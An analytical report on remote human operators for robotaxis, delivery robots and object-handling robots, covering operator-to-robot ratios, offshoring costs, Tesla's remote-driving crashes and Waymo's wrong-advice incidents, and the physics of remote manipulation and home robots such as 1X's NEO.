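Waymo's letter contains enough information to estimate its costs, although the company treats the exact ratio of cars to operators as a trade secret. Dividing the whole fleet by the operators on duty overstates the number of cars each person handles, because some cars are always charging, being cleaned or parked until morning. If a third of the fleet were off the road, the ratio would be about 29 cars per operator.

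Cost per trip is a better measure. Waymo's 400,000 paid trips a week are about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each of the 70 operators on duty. At $30 an hour, remote help would cost about 88 cents a trip. A human driver on the same pay who completed two trips an hour would cost $15 a trip. With 34 trips an hour, each operator could spend an average of at most 1 minute 46 seconds on a trip, or about 74 seconds if they were busy 70 per cent of the time.

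### The Seoul delivery robots

Baemin's figures improved the most. Lee reports that one operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three when the service began in February 2025. Over the same period, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth. These two changes are consistent with the formula. If each robot needs an eighth of the attention, one person can look after eight times as many, which is 16 to 24 robots. The company credits its monitoring system, which used to require operators to watch every robot continuously and now gives them a task only when a robot needs help.

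The size of the service may also limit the ratio, because it has only a little over 20 robots. Other figures from Lee suggest that the operator has time to spare. The robots drive about 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, which is 99.2 per cent of their distance, and people help them over the other 56 kilometres or so. At a walking pace of 5 kilometres an hour, that takes about 11 of the roughly 420 hours the service is open each month. Even if each intervention took five times as long as the movement itself, one operator would be busy for only 13 per cent of the time.

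The robots are not busy either. The 20 robots together drive 7,000 kilometres a month, which is less than 12 kilometres a day each, or under one kilometre per hour of service. One operator at the illustrative $30 an hour would cost $420 a day, or $1.80 per kilometre driven, though actual pay in Seoul may well differ. Twice as many orders would cut the cost per kilometre almost in half, even if the robots' software did not improve, because the same operator could handle the extra requests.

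Kim Byung-oh, who heads Baemin's robotics laboratory, expects the business to be profitable enough once it has 2,000 to 3,000 robots across the country, according to an interview in 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화*. A fleet of that size would spread the operators' idle time over more robots, but it would also need enough customers. Kim says some people hesitate to use the robots because they have to come down to the ground floor to collect their orders.

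Serve Robotics has more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the early rollout of a new navigation model cut interventions by a third and raised speeds in crowded places by more than half. In the example with 20 minutes alone and one minute of help, a third fewer interventions would let each robot run for 30 minutes alone, so one operator could help 31 robots instead of 21. That would save less than 50 cents per robot-hour. The extra speed is probably worth more, since a faster robot can make more deliveries with the same hardware.

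### How much labour remains

The ratio of robots to remote operators overstates the saving in labour because it leaves out other workers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Leah Kaplan, Lola Nurullaeva and John Paul Helveston that counts them. The study drew on company and regulatory documents, observations of commercial services, and interviews with 27 experts. Its models suggest that replacing taxis with robotaxis would remove 57 to 76 per cent of frontline jobs and shift the remaining jobs towards higher pay. With one operator for every 43 cars and no other workers, the reduction would be about 98 per cent. The difference comes largely from people who work on the cars and with the customers.

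In the second study, from 2026, Kaplan, Zoe Szajnfarber and Helveston explain why the driver's work does not simply disappear. A taxi driver also cleans the car, helps passengers and deals with breakdowns. Automation spreads some of those tasks over several jobs, combines others into one new job, and creates new work such as remote assistance. The study does not estimate how many people the industry will need, which depends on the ratios that companies are reluctant to publish.

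Salvador also cites the International Energy Agency, which estimates that the driver can account for over half the cost of a conventional taxi. Removing that cost saves much more than the 88 cents a trip spent on remote help. But the agency also finds that robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in the United States and China, because the cars, maintenance and control centres are expensive. In the 2024 model, whether robotaxis could compete depended most on how much of the time the cars were in use and how far they drove in a year.

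### Moving the work to cheaper countries

Companies can hire remote operators where wages are lower. Suppose an operator overseas costs $10 an hour, a third of the American figure in the examples. The saving depends heavily on how much help each robot needs.

| Robots per operator | Cost per robot-hour at $30 | Cost per robot-hour at $10 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
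| 3 | $10.00 | $3.33 | $6.67 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 43 | $0.70 | $0.23 | $0.47 |

Cheap labour could decide whether a business is possible if people steer its robots all the time, but for a robotaxi fleet like Waymo's the saving is modest. If each of the 35 or so operators on duty in the Philippines cost $20 an hour less than an American, Waymo would save about $6 million a year, or 29 cents a trip.

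Lower operator pay also makes it cheaper to answer requests quickly. In the previous section's example of a pool with 10 requests a minute, raising the number of operators from 12 to 15 cut the mean wait from 13 seconds to about one. The three extra operators would cost $90 an hour in the United States and $30 overseas, so a company that offshores might sensibly spend part of its saving on extra operators. Faster help is perhaps the best economic argument for offshoring, though companies may not spend the saving this way.

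In its letter, Waymo explains its overseas staffing as a way to provide round-the-clock cover for a service that is expanding around the world. In winter, a night shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in California runs from 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. in Manila. The company can therefore staff American nights with people who are awake anyway, which should reduce fatigue and any extra pay for night work. This justifies having a team in a distant time zone, but not necessarily a low-wage team.

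Hiring operators overseas saves less than the difference in pay. Waymo hires them through vendors, who presumably charge for their own managers and profit, and Waymo's staff also supervise the work. Its emergency team in the United States still has to be staffed at night. Critics object that overseas staff may be less safe, but that dispute is more about licences, training and oversight than cost.

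Remote help is also a political liability. In its letter, Tesla presents its all-American operators as a source of "high-quality American jobs", while Waymo argues in its own that its remote staff are few compared with the mechanics, cleaners and other local workers its service employs. Waymo is right about the numbers. Staffing 70 desks around the clock takes only about 300 full-time workers, so moving the Philippine half of those jobs to the United States would create roughly 150 American jobs.

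## Is it safer for the remote person to advise or to take the controls?

Of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey, six (Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional and Nuro) let their operators advise a vehicle but not drive it. Tesla's operators can do both. Operators have made mistakes on public roads under both arrangements, and those mistakes are the best available evidence on which is safer.

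### The case for each design

When remote operators only advise, the vehicle's software controls every movement and can reject their advice. May Mobility wrote in its letter that its operators have no access to the systems that steer, brake and set the speed. Motional's software cannot hand over driving authority. Nuro designed its software to override any advice that could create a risk, and Waymo checks each software release to confirm that its cars refuse unsafe paths.

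The argument for this design is that a dangerous movement requires two mistakes, one by the operator and one by the software. If 1 in 100 pieces of advice is bad and the software's veto catches 95 per cent of those, only 1 piece of advice in 2,000 leads to a bad movement. But this assumes that the software catches errors as well when it asks for help as it does at other times, and there is good reason to doubt that.

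Tesla's operators normally advise too, but as a last resort they may drive a stopped or nearly stopped car at up to 10 mph. Tesla's software has to grant access, and it checks the car's condition and limits acceleration. But Tesla lists no check on where the operator steers, which would be the equivalent of the veto.

Tesla argues that taking the controls remotely gets a badly placed car out of the way quickly, whereas an advice-only car may have to stay where it is if its software cannot find an acceptable path. The low speed also limits the damage from a mistake, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the energy it would have at 30 mph. Waymo evidently accepts part of this argument, since it built its own 2-mph tool for stranded cars.

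### Tesla's remote-control crashes

Companies that run automated cars in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, and each report includes a short narrative. Tesla, unlike Waymo, Zoox and May Mobility, kept all its narratives confidential until May 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. The released narratives showed that remote operators had been driving in two of Tesla's first 17 crashes.

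In July 2025, a Tesla taxi in Austin stopped on the right-hand side of a street and would not go forward. The safety monitor, an employee riding along to oversee the car, asked for support. A remote operator took over, sped up, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. This was one of only two crashes with injuries among the 17 in an earlier tally by Electrek.

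In January 2026, also in Austin, another monitor asked for help with navigation at 3.44 am. The operator took over while the car was stopped, drove straight on, and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre (NHTSA, *Report 13781-14043*, 2026).

The next crash happened in Houston in May 2026, about a month after Tesla started its service there with a handful of cars. A car with no passenger had stopped on a dead-end residential road. According to Tesla's account in NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car went onto a grassy slope while an operator was helping it out, then hit a hidden tree stump as the operator kept trying to recover it. The car was moving at 2 mph, and nobody was hurt.

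Two more such crashes have happened since. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that a remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes Tesla's taxis had between July 2025 and September 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla did not explain why the fifth car needed an operator.

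None of the three crashes described above began as an emergency. The cars were at the side of a street, at a construction site in the middle of the night, and in a dead end. None had a passenger, and in the two Austin cases an employee was in the car and could presumably have driven it. Tesla may have been practising for a service without employees in the cars, which would be reasonable. But its main argument for remote control is that it quickly gets a car out of a dangerous place, and that does not seem to apply here.

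The 10-mph cap kept the crashes minor, but it may still be too high. If an operator takes one second to react and the connection adds a half-second delay, the car travels 6.7 metres at 10 mph before the brakes begin to work, compared with 1.3 metres at 2 mph. A car can still hit something at 2 mph, as the Houston crash shows, but it then has only one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at 10 mph.

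The public reports don't explain why the operators made these mistakes. Signal delay, a poor camera view, unfamiliar controls and inattention are all plausible causes. A driver in the car might also have misjudged the stump, but would have felt the slope.

Remote operators seem to crash far more often per mile than Tesla's software. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the first 17 crashes by cause. In eight, somebody else ran into the Tesla or caused the contact. In seven, the car touched something while the software was driving, and in two, it did so while a remote operator was driving. To match the software's crash rate, the operators would have to have driven two-ninths of the total distance. They are very unlikely to have driven that far, because remote driving is a last resort and is capped at 10 mph.

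This comparison is unfair to the operators in one way, because they take over only where the software is already stuck. Two crashes are also a very small sample. Tesla has no reason to file a crash report when an operator gets a car out of a dead end without hitting anything, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision is true by definition.

### When advice was wrong

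In January 2024, a Waymo car carrying a passenger in San Francisco stopped at an intersection with construction work and requested remote help. The operator missed that the traffic light was red and told the car to go. According to Templeton's *Waymo Runs A Red Light And The Difference Between Humans And Robots*, the car entered the intersection, detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. No injuries were reported. Waymo temporarily kept its cars away from the intersection, remapped it and gave its operators more training.

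Waymo's crash report on the incident, NHTSA's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), records that the car started to move while facing a red light. It does not mention a remote operator, and the field for the type of operator reads "None". Motorhead found no remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. That is good evidence that nobody was steering those cars remotely, but it is no evidence of how often bad advice came before a crash, since the one case that outsiders know of would not show up in the search.

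In Tesla's report on the barricade crash, the operator field also reads "None", and only the narrative mentions a remote driver. Tesla reported that the automated system was engaged in all five of its remote-control crashes. A researcher who relied on the standard fields would have blamed the software for both companies' mistakes.

The better-documented case of bad advice happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, when an operator wrongly answered "No" to a query from a Waymo car about whether a school bus's signals were active. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, according to the NTSB. Four others drove past before the answer came. The Waymo car then passed the bus too, and the vehicle behind followed it.

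The software did the right thing at first and a person undid it. But Waymo cars had been illegally passing school buses in Austin since the start of the school year, so this case doesn't show that the software could be trusted with them. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January incident came a month later, and the school district reported another incident two days after that. NTSB has described an operator's role only in the 12 January incident.

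Waymo could have relied less on the operators' answers. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* says the district asked Waymo to stop running during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman says Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used the buses' online tracking data to avoid them. Koopman expects the investigators' final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Why the veto did not help

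The onboard veto works well when the robot's own sensors can measure the relevant facts. The car in San Francisco braked because its sensors detected the moped, regardless of what the operator had told it. If a remote driver had been pressing the accelerator, the car would have had this protection only if its software could still brake.

The car in Austin had no such check on the answer, because its question was about what its software was uncertain of. A veto can do little in such a case. Suppose that operators answer this sort of question correctly 98 per cent of the time, and that the software has its own estimate of the chance that the signals are active. By Bayes' rule, a "No" multiplies the odds that the signals are active by 2/98, the chance of a wrong "No" divided by the chance of a right one.

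| Software's estimate before asking | Estimate after one "No" | Estimate after a "No" from two people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 95% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

A car that started at 60 per cent would now put the chance at 3 per cent and would probably go. Only a car that was almost certain beforehand would have good reason to reject the answer, and such a car has little need to ask. Waymo wrote that its cars sometimes request advice as an extra precaution, even when they could confidently proceed. The veto should be much stronger then, but those are also the cases where help matters least.

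Multiplying the two error rates therefore underestimates how often bad movements occur. If the veto catches 95 per cent of bad advice in general but only 20 per cent when the software's confidence is low, then 1 piece of advice in 125 leads to a bad movement, instead of 1 in 2,000.

Judging by the last column, one remedy is to ask a second operator before a car does something that would be dangerous if the first answer were wrong. This would take a few more seconds of operator time, and such questions are rare. The figures assume that the two operators make mistakes independently, but they may well make the same mistake if they see the same dim or badly angled picture, so the second should preferably see a different camera or a replay.

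A simpler remedy is to treat the two answers differently. A mistaken "Yes" keeps the car stopped a little longer than necessary, but a mistaken "No" could kill a child. The car could therefore accept a "Yes" at once but not act on a "No" until its own sensors confirm it. In this case it would have had to wait only until the bus drove off. If cars followed this rule for most requests, they would block the road again, but a taxi spends little of its day near school buses.

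### Is an adviser a driver in all but name?

Giving a one-word answer that sets a car moving looks a lot like pressing the accelerator. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* develops this point through a series of small changes to an imaginary shuttle. The shuttle steers itself along a fixed track, so its driver only has to stop and go at traffic lights.

In Koopman's example, a driver on board a shuttle who mistakes a red light for green and hits somebody is plainly responsible. Koopman then changes the job in steps. The driver moves to a remote centre with a video feed, and two buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals. Next, software takes over most of the driving while the person supervises. The software then starts to display the question "Is this light green or red?" when it is uncertain, and after that the person connects to the shuttle only when the question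 appears. The button press becomes one input among many to a machine-learning system, which engineers have trained to move the shuttle when the person presses "go". Finally, with no technical change, the company renames the job "remote assistant" and announces that nobody drives its shuttles remotely.

Koopman challenges readers to identify the point at which the remote person stops being a driver. If there is no such point, Koopman argues, anyone whose advice is very likely to affect a vehicle's safety should owe other road users the same care as a driver. Otherwise, Koopman worries, companies will pass human mistakes through the software and nobody will be answerable for them.

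The argument is convincing that an adviser can be as responsible as a driver. If an operator wrongly reports a green light, the software's part in carrying out the instruction doesn't seem to excuse the operator or the company. But the argument doesn't show that the two designs are equally dangerous. The thought experiment leaves out steering and the software's ability to avoid obstacles after the person has pressed "go", so an adviser can still be less able than a driver to cause a crash. In San Francisco, a rider fell, but the software's ability to avoid obstacles prevented a collision.

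Responsibility affects safety indirectly, because a company that has to answer for its operators' mistakes has more reason to prevent them. In 2025, Waymo had the auditing firm TÜV SÜD check whether its operators' work fits the industry's definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The auditors also looked at training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's guidance. But Koopman's shuttle company could also meet the definition, so a published rate of wrong answers would be more informative.

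### When a person helped

Some of the clearest benefits of remote operators come after a crash. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts of a crash on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The girl had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25-mph zone, about 12 metres past the end of a 15-mph zone. It braked but hit the girl, who fell and then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

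An operator in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The car had no passenger who could have done this.

No remote operator could have prevented the collision, because a car travelling at 17 mph covers about 10 metres during one second of human reaction time and a 300-millisecond signal delay. Waymo wrote to Senator Markey that its requests for help are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time. Remote driving would be no better suited to avoiding a child who runs out.

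A person can also help by keeping a car still. Templeton recalls a crash in which another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Cruise car hit her, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and pulled over with her underneath it. Templeton hopes a human driver would have looked for her before moving.

This was the reverse of the school-bus problem. The software was confident and wrong, and a person with a camera view under or around the car might have stopped it. To do that, the operator would need a veto over the software. Motional's operators have something close to one, since they can direct a car to stop while they assess an unusual scene. Waymo alerts its staff within about 100 milliseconds of a possible collision, but it designed its cars to pull over whether or not a person confirms the collision. Pulling over gets a damaged car out of traffic. If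 somebody might be under it, though, the car should stay where it is until a person has looked, even if it blocks the lane. The Santa Monica car did roughly this, stopping in its lane and moving only later.

### The missing denominator

A proper comparison of the designs would divide the number of crashes or dangerous movements by the number of times operators stepped in, but no company publishes how often its operators step in. May Mobility argued in its letter that these figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead, while Waymo called them trade secrets.

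Markey also asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote help played a part. Only Motional answered directly, saying there had been none. Aurora repeated that its operators cannot drive. May Mobility and Zoox referred to their federal crash reports, and Waymo treated the information as confidential. Tesla's published answers don't address the question, although two of its remote-control crashes had already happened.

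Tesla's taxis drove nearly 2 million miles without a safety monitor between January and September 2026, and Motorhead counts three remote-control crashes since that service began. The crash rate under remote control depends heavily on how often operators took the controls, and that number is missing. The table shows the crash rate if they had done so at various rates.

| Remote takeovers | Number in 2 million miles | Crashes per takeover |
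|---|---|---|
| One every 1,000 miles | 2,000 | 1 in 670 |
| One every 100 miles | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| One every 10 miles | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |

Tesla describes direct control as a rare last resort. If that is right, the true figure is probably near the top of the table, and each takeover is quite risky, though the damage has been slight. If each takeover is instead very safe, takeovers must be common, and the cars depend on remote drivers far more than Tesla suggests. Tesla could settle this by publishing the number of takeovers.

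For Waymo, the uncertainty is in the opposite direction, because its operators answer many requests and their mistakes are hard to see. If each of the 70 operators on duty were busy 70 per cent of the time and spent 30 seconds on a request, they would answer about a million requests a week. Even if 99.9 per cent of the answers were correct, 1,000 a week would be wrong. Nearly all of those would have to be harmless, or the public would have noticed.

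The two wrong answers that outsiders know about came to light partly by luck. Waymo reported the red-light incident to the government because its passenger thought the moped might be damaged. Koopman notes that most reports of robotaxis passing school buses come from Austin because the buses there have cameras that record passing vehicles. In Atlanta, such reports depend on somebody happening to see it. The public doesn't learn about wrong answers that nobody films or complains about.

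By Waymo's count, its cars were in 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million miles without a driver. This is strong evidence that software, operators and choice of roads together produce a safe service, but it doesn't show how much the operators contribute. The software might be so good that occasional bad advice has little visible effect, or the advice might prevent many crashes. The figure also leaves out illegal manoeuvres that happen to end well, so it would not include the incidents with the school bus or the fallen moped rider. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do, which is compatible with having few serious crashes.

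The companies already have the data for a better test. Waymo logs every interaction and grades a sample of its operators' answers for correctness, so it could publish the share that were wrong and the share of those wrong answers that the software rejected. It could also compare the minute after a car acts on advice with similar minutes when the car acted alone, though it would have to account for cars asking for help in harder places.

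### Advice for most requests, control for a few

Without those figures, the case for advice depends mainly on which mistakes each design allows. Giving operators the controls would not have prevented the known failures of advice. An operator who wrongly believes that a bus has finished loading would pass it whether advising the car or driving it. But remote control adds the risk of steering into things, and Tesla's operators hit a fence, a barricade and a tree stump. An onboard check for obstacles would probably have prevented the fence and barricade crashes.

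The best counterargument is that remote drivers may look more carefully than advisers. The operator in San Francisco was dealing with a construction site and missed a red light. Someone driving the car remotely might have checked the light out of habit, whereas an adviser may look only at what the question is about. Nobody seems to have tested this on real requests. Companies could reduce the risk without handing over the controls by showing the traffic light's color next to every question whose answer could make a car move.

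Remote control is most useful when a car is stuck in a dangerous place and its software can't find a way out. Even then, the operator could steer while the software can still brake for obstacles, at a speed closer to Waymo's 2 mph than to Tesla's 10 mph. But the software may be stuck because it has mistaken something harmless, such as an empty bag, for an obstacle, and it would then brake when the operator tried to drive on. The operator would need a way to overrule it, perhaps only at a crawl and after a second person has checked the same spot and agreed that it is clear.

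## Does remote help work for robots that handle objects?

A driverless car that asks for help usually needs a decision, and its software can then do the driving. A robot that handles objects may fail even after making the right decision. For example, it may find the right can, plan a reasonable grasp, and then drop the can. Telling it to pick up the can doesn't help because the fault is in the movement, which an operator can often correct only by taking over the arm.

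Remote help works where mistakes have minor consequences and the robot can wait, as in a warehouse or the back room of a shop. In homes it has so far been slow, and the operator sees much of the home.

### What contact changes

Unlike a remote driver, who tries not to touch anything, a person operating a robot hand remotely has to touch objects with about the right force. Video shows a gripper closing around a wine glass but not how hard it squeezes, because glass hardly bends before it breaks. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, force measurements revealed the cause of a failed grasp far more reliably than camera images did. An operator with only a video feed doesn't have those measurements.

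Delay makes it harder to control how hard a robot presses on things. Suppose an operator lowers a robot's hand towards a table at 10 centimetres per second, with a round-trip delay of 0.3 seconds. By the time the operator sees the hand touch the table, their own hand has moved 3 centimetres past the point that matches the tabletop, and the robot's arm pushes down to follow it. A stiff arm that pushes with 20 newtons for every centimetre it is short of its target position would press on the table with 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram object. An arm one-tenth as stiff would press with 6 newtons. The operator's reaction time would increase both forces.

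A safe stop is also harder to define. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil keeps the pan in the air, and opening its hand would be worse because the oil would spill. If it freezes while gripping somebody's arm, that person is trapped. To stop safely, the robot would have to sit down, put the pan on a surface or loosen its grip without an operator's help, since it may be stopping because it lost its connection. But putting down a pan is itself a handling task, and the robot may have stopped because it was failing at one.

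The onboard veto also works differently for a robot arm. A car's software can reject any path that runs into something, but an arm's software can't reject all contact, because the arm has to touch objects to do its job. It can still stop the arm from exceeding a set force or moving towards a person's face.

### Ways to control a distant arm

The most common equipment is a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers or cameras that track the operator's bare hands. The headset shows the view from the robot's cameras, and software works out which joint angles would put the robot's hand where the operator's hand is. The operator can usually press a button to disconnect their hand from the robot's, move it back to a comfortable position, and reconnect. Headsets are cheap and work with many kinds of robot, but the operator can't feel what the robot touches, and the picture lags behind their head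 movements, which can make them sick.

A *leader arm* is a small copy of the robot's arm that stands on the operator's desk. The operator moves it by hand, and each joint of the robot's arm copies the matching joint. This makes it easier to reach around obstacles, because the operator controls the elbow as well as the hand and can feel when a joint has reached its limit. But the leader arm must match the robot, which is awkward for an operator who helps several kinds of robot.

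Motors in the operator's device can also push back with the force that the robot feels. This *force feedback* works well when the operator is in the next room and badly over long distances, for a reason that a little mathematics makes clear. Suppose the robot's hand presses on something with stiffness *K*, so that the force grows by *K* for every unit of distance pushed in. If the round trip takes *τ* seconds and the operator's hand moves at speed *v*, the force that the operator feels belongs to a position about *vτ* behind the present one. It is therefore wrong by about *Kvτ*. While the operator pushes in, the force is too weak by that amount. While the hand moves back out, the force is too strong. In both cases the error pushes the hand further the way it is already going, like friction in reverse. The device will start to bounce unless the real friction in the operator's arm and the device,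 *b*, is large enough:

*b* > *Kτ* (approximately)

If the damping *b* is 20 newtons per metre-per-second and the robot presses on a table with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the delay has to be below about 10 milliseconds for the operator to feel the contact safely. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the operator could safely feel only things softer than about 67 newtons per metre, such as a cushion. To tolerate longer delays, engineers can scale the force down, which makes the contact feel faint, or add artificial friction, which makes the controls harder to move.

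*Shared control* avoids the problem by having the robot manage contact itself. The operator sets a goal, such as "lift this grape", and software on the robot adjusts the grip using the robot's own sensors, with no network delay. This is Ferrell and Sheridan's supervisory control applied to a hand. The hands that the robotics company 1X showed in July 2026 for NEO, its humanoid home robot, have the necessary hardware. According to 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, sensors in the fingers measure pressure, sideways force and the beginnings of a slip. When a grape starts to slide, the hand can support it from below instead of pinching harder. However, 钟 also cites a *WIRED* report that engineers had pre-programmed some of the demonstration or controlled it remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that NEO has impressive hardware but still needs reliable autonomy before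 it can handle everyday chores.

Limits on force and speed protect people and crockery whoever controls the robot, even a careless operator. But a limit that is safe for a wine glass may be too low for a heavy door. Notebookcheck reports that opening the refrigerator was the hardest part of fetching a bottle of water in an early test of 1X's NEO robot, and suggests that 1X deliberately chose sensitivity over strength. The best limit depends on the object, so the robot needs to recognise what it is holding.

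### Warehouse picking

Unlike most robots that handle objects, warehouse arms that move items from one bin to another can be helped with advice alone. Many of their failures come from gripping an item in the wrong place, such as putting a suction cup on a crease in a plastic bag. The robot sends a picture of the bin, the operator clicks on a better spot or marks where one parcel ends and the next begins, and the arm tries again. The delay is harmless because nothing in the bin moves while the operator looks.

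Companies prefer a click to taking over the arm because it lets one operator look after more arms. Suppose an arm picks 600 items an hour and fails at 2 per cent of them, which is one failure every five minutes. By Olsen and Goodrich's formula, an operator who needs 10 seconds per failure can look after 31 arms, but one who has to steer the arm for a minute each time can look after only 6. A worker in the building who needs a minute to walk over and sort out the bin could also look after about 6.

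Plus One Robotics, a Texas company that sells this kind of help, has advertised that one remote worker can supervise up to 50 robots. That is plausible if the robots fail somewhat less often than in the example or the workers answer more quickly.

Remote workers can't completely replace the people in the building, because clicking on a screen doesn't help when a bag has torn or an item has rolled under the conveyor. But the arm can usually skip a difficult bin and carry on, so even slow help causes little delay.

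### Tokyo's shelf-stocking robots

Telexistence, a Tokyo startup, has put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson convenience stores to restock the drinks shelves. Workers at Astro Robotics in Manila monitor them around the clock, according to a report by the news site Rest of World, excerpted by Human Progress. When a robot drops a can or knocks one over, an operator puts on a headset and uses hand controllers to recover the can.

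Remote help suits this robot because it handles a few similar shapes, works away from customers, and can leave a fallen can for several minutes. A shop assistant might pick the can up faster than someone in Manila, but would have to leave the till to do it. Sparing staff that interruption is part of what Telexistence sells. According to the South China Morning Post, FamilyMart pays a monthly fee that covers the robot's labour, its maintenance and the remote workers, so Telexistence bears the cost of its robots' mistakes.

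The robots rarely fail, but how often depends on the measure. NVIDIA, which supplies the computing hardware, says the robots restock drinks automatically more than 98 per cent of the time. A busy store needs to restock more than 1,000 drinks a day, so a 2 per cent failure rate would mean about 20 failures a day. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises the Rest of World report, says the robots falter about 4 per cent of the time. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* says an operator steps in about 50 times in an eight-hour shift, for up to five minutes each time.

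According to both summaries, one operator looks after up to 50 robots, which can't be typical if the other figures are right. If 50 robots each needed help 4 per cent of the time, on average two would need it at any moment. Fifty interventions of five minutes take 250 minutes, a little over half a shift. A robot that needs help 4 per cent of the time needs about 19 minutes of it per shift, so 250 minutes would cover about 13 robots.

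The number of staff also suggests that the ratio of 50 is probably a ceiling for quiet hours. Human Progress reports around 60 staff. If they are the whole workforce and each works five shifts a week, about 14 are on duty at any time, or one for every 21 stores. If all 60 are on duty at once, there is one for every 5 stores.

The ratio matters because a shelf-stocking robot saves little labour. According to The Robot Report, each one replaces one to three hours of human work a day. Assuming shop staff cost $8 an hour, that is worth $8 to $24 a day per store.

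Operators in Manila earn $250 to $315 a month, about the same as a call-centre agent, according to Outsource Accelerator. That is roughly $1.60 an hour. Astro Robotics' own 2023 job advertisement, *VR Operator*, offered similar pay, at 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month. SoraNews24 (2022) reported an advertisement for robot pilots in Japan with pay starting at 1,450 yen an hour, then about $11. The table shows the wage cost per store of round-the-clock cover at each rate.

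| Stores per operator | Wages per store per day, Manila | Wages per store per day, Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $7.70 | $52.80 |
| 21 | $1.80 | $12.60 |
| 50 | $0.80 | $5.30 |

With 5 stores per operator, Japanese wages would cost more than twice the highest estimate of the labour costs a robot could save. Even with 21 stores, they would take up half of that estimate, before the cost of the robot itself. Offshoring therefore seems essential to this business, whereas it saves Waymo a modest amount per trip. Offshoring would matter less if the robots failed less often.

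At fifty interventions a shift, an operator puts on the headset about every ten minutes. Rowel Atienza, a machine-learning professor at the University of the Philippines, told Rest of World that this can be exhausting. He compared it to teleportation, because operators are suddenly disconnected from their surroundings, which could cause accidents. Outsource Accelerator also mentions cybersickness, the nausea that virtual reality can cause. Neither article reports how many operators suffer from it or how badly. An ordinary screen might be enough for simple recoveries, such as standing a can upright, and would let operators use the headset less often.

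The advertised job calls for experience in call centres and technical support but not in virtual reality, and it includes paid training, so people can evidently learn to recover a can on the job. The work is strictly on site, in an office in Makati, Metro Manila, and recordings of it also serve as training data for the robots.

### NEO in the home

Homes are much harder for robots to work in than a back room full of cans. Every kitchen is different, the objects are more varied and often fragile, and people and pets walk about. In October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for its home robot, NEO, which is meant to fetch things, open doors, tidy up and eventually fold laundry. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to DroneXL (2025). For a chore NEO cannot do on its own, the owner can schedule a session with a "1X Expert", an operator in the United States who steers the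 robot through the chore.

1X does not seem to have delivered a NEO to any paying customer by early December 2026, though its launch announcement promised the first deliveries in 2026, mainly in the United States. 1X aims to build 10,000 robots in the first year of its factory in Hayward, California, and eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that customers reserved that capacity within five days. But the first robots off the line have gone to testing, including in employees' homes, according to 1X's *NEO Factory*. On 3 November 2026, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* and wrote that the chief executive had promised to get robots into homes within the year.

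1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) do not guarantee customers a delivery date. The $200 deposit buys a place on a waiting list, and 1X may cancel at any time and return the money. The terms also limit the company's liability to the deposit. Customers will see a separate contract for the delivered robot when they buy it. That contract should matter more to them because it may determine who pays when an operator breaks something.

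There is little independent evidence of how well NEO works, and it comes from an early version. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried the robot before the launch, and Fortune (2025) says it did none of its tasks autonomously and sometimes fell over. Notebookcheck describes what is probably the same test. Under remote control, NEO took 1 minute 7 seconds to get a bottle of water from the refrigerator and hand it to somebody a few steps away, though it did well with a vacuum cleaner. 1X has since improved the hands and software, but in October 2026 Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian magazine article, still described NEO as controlled by an operator in a headset.

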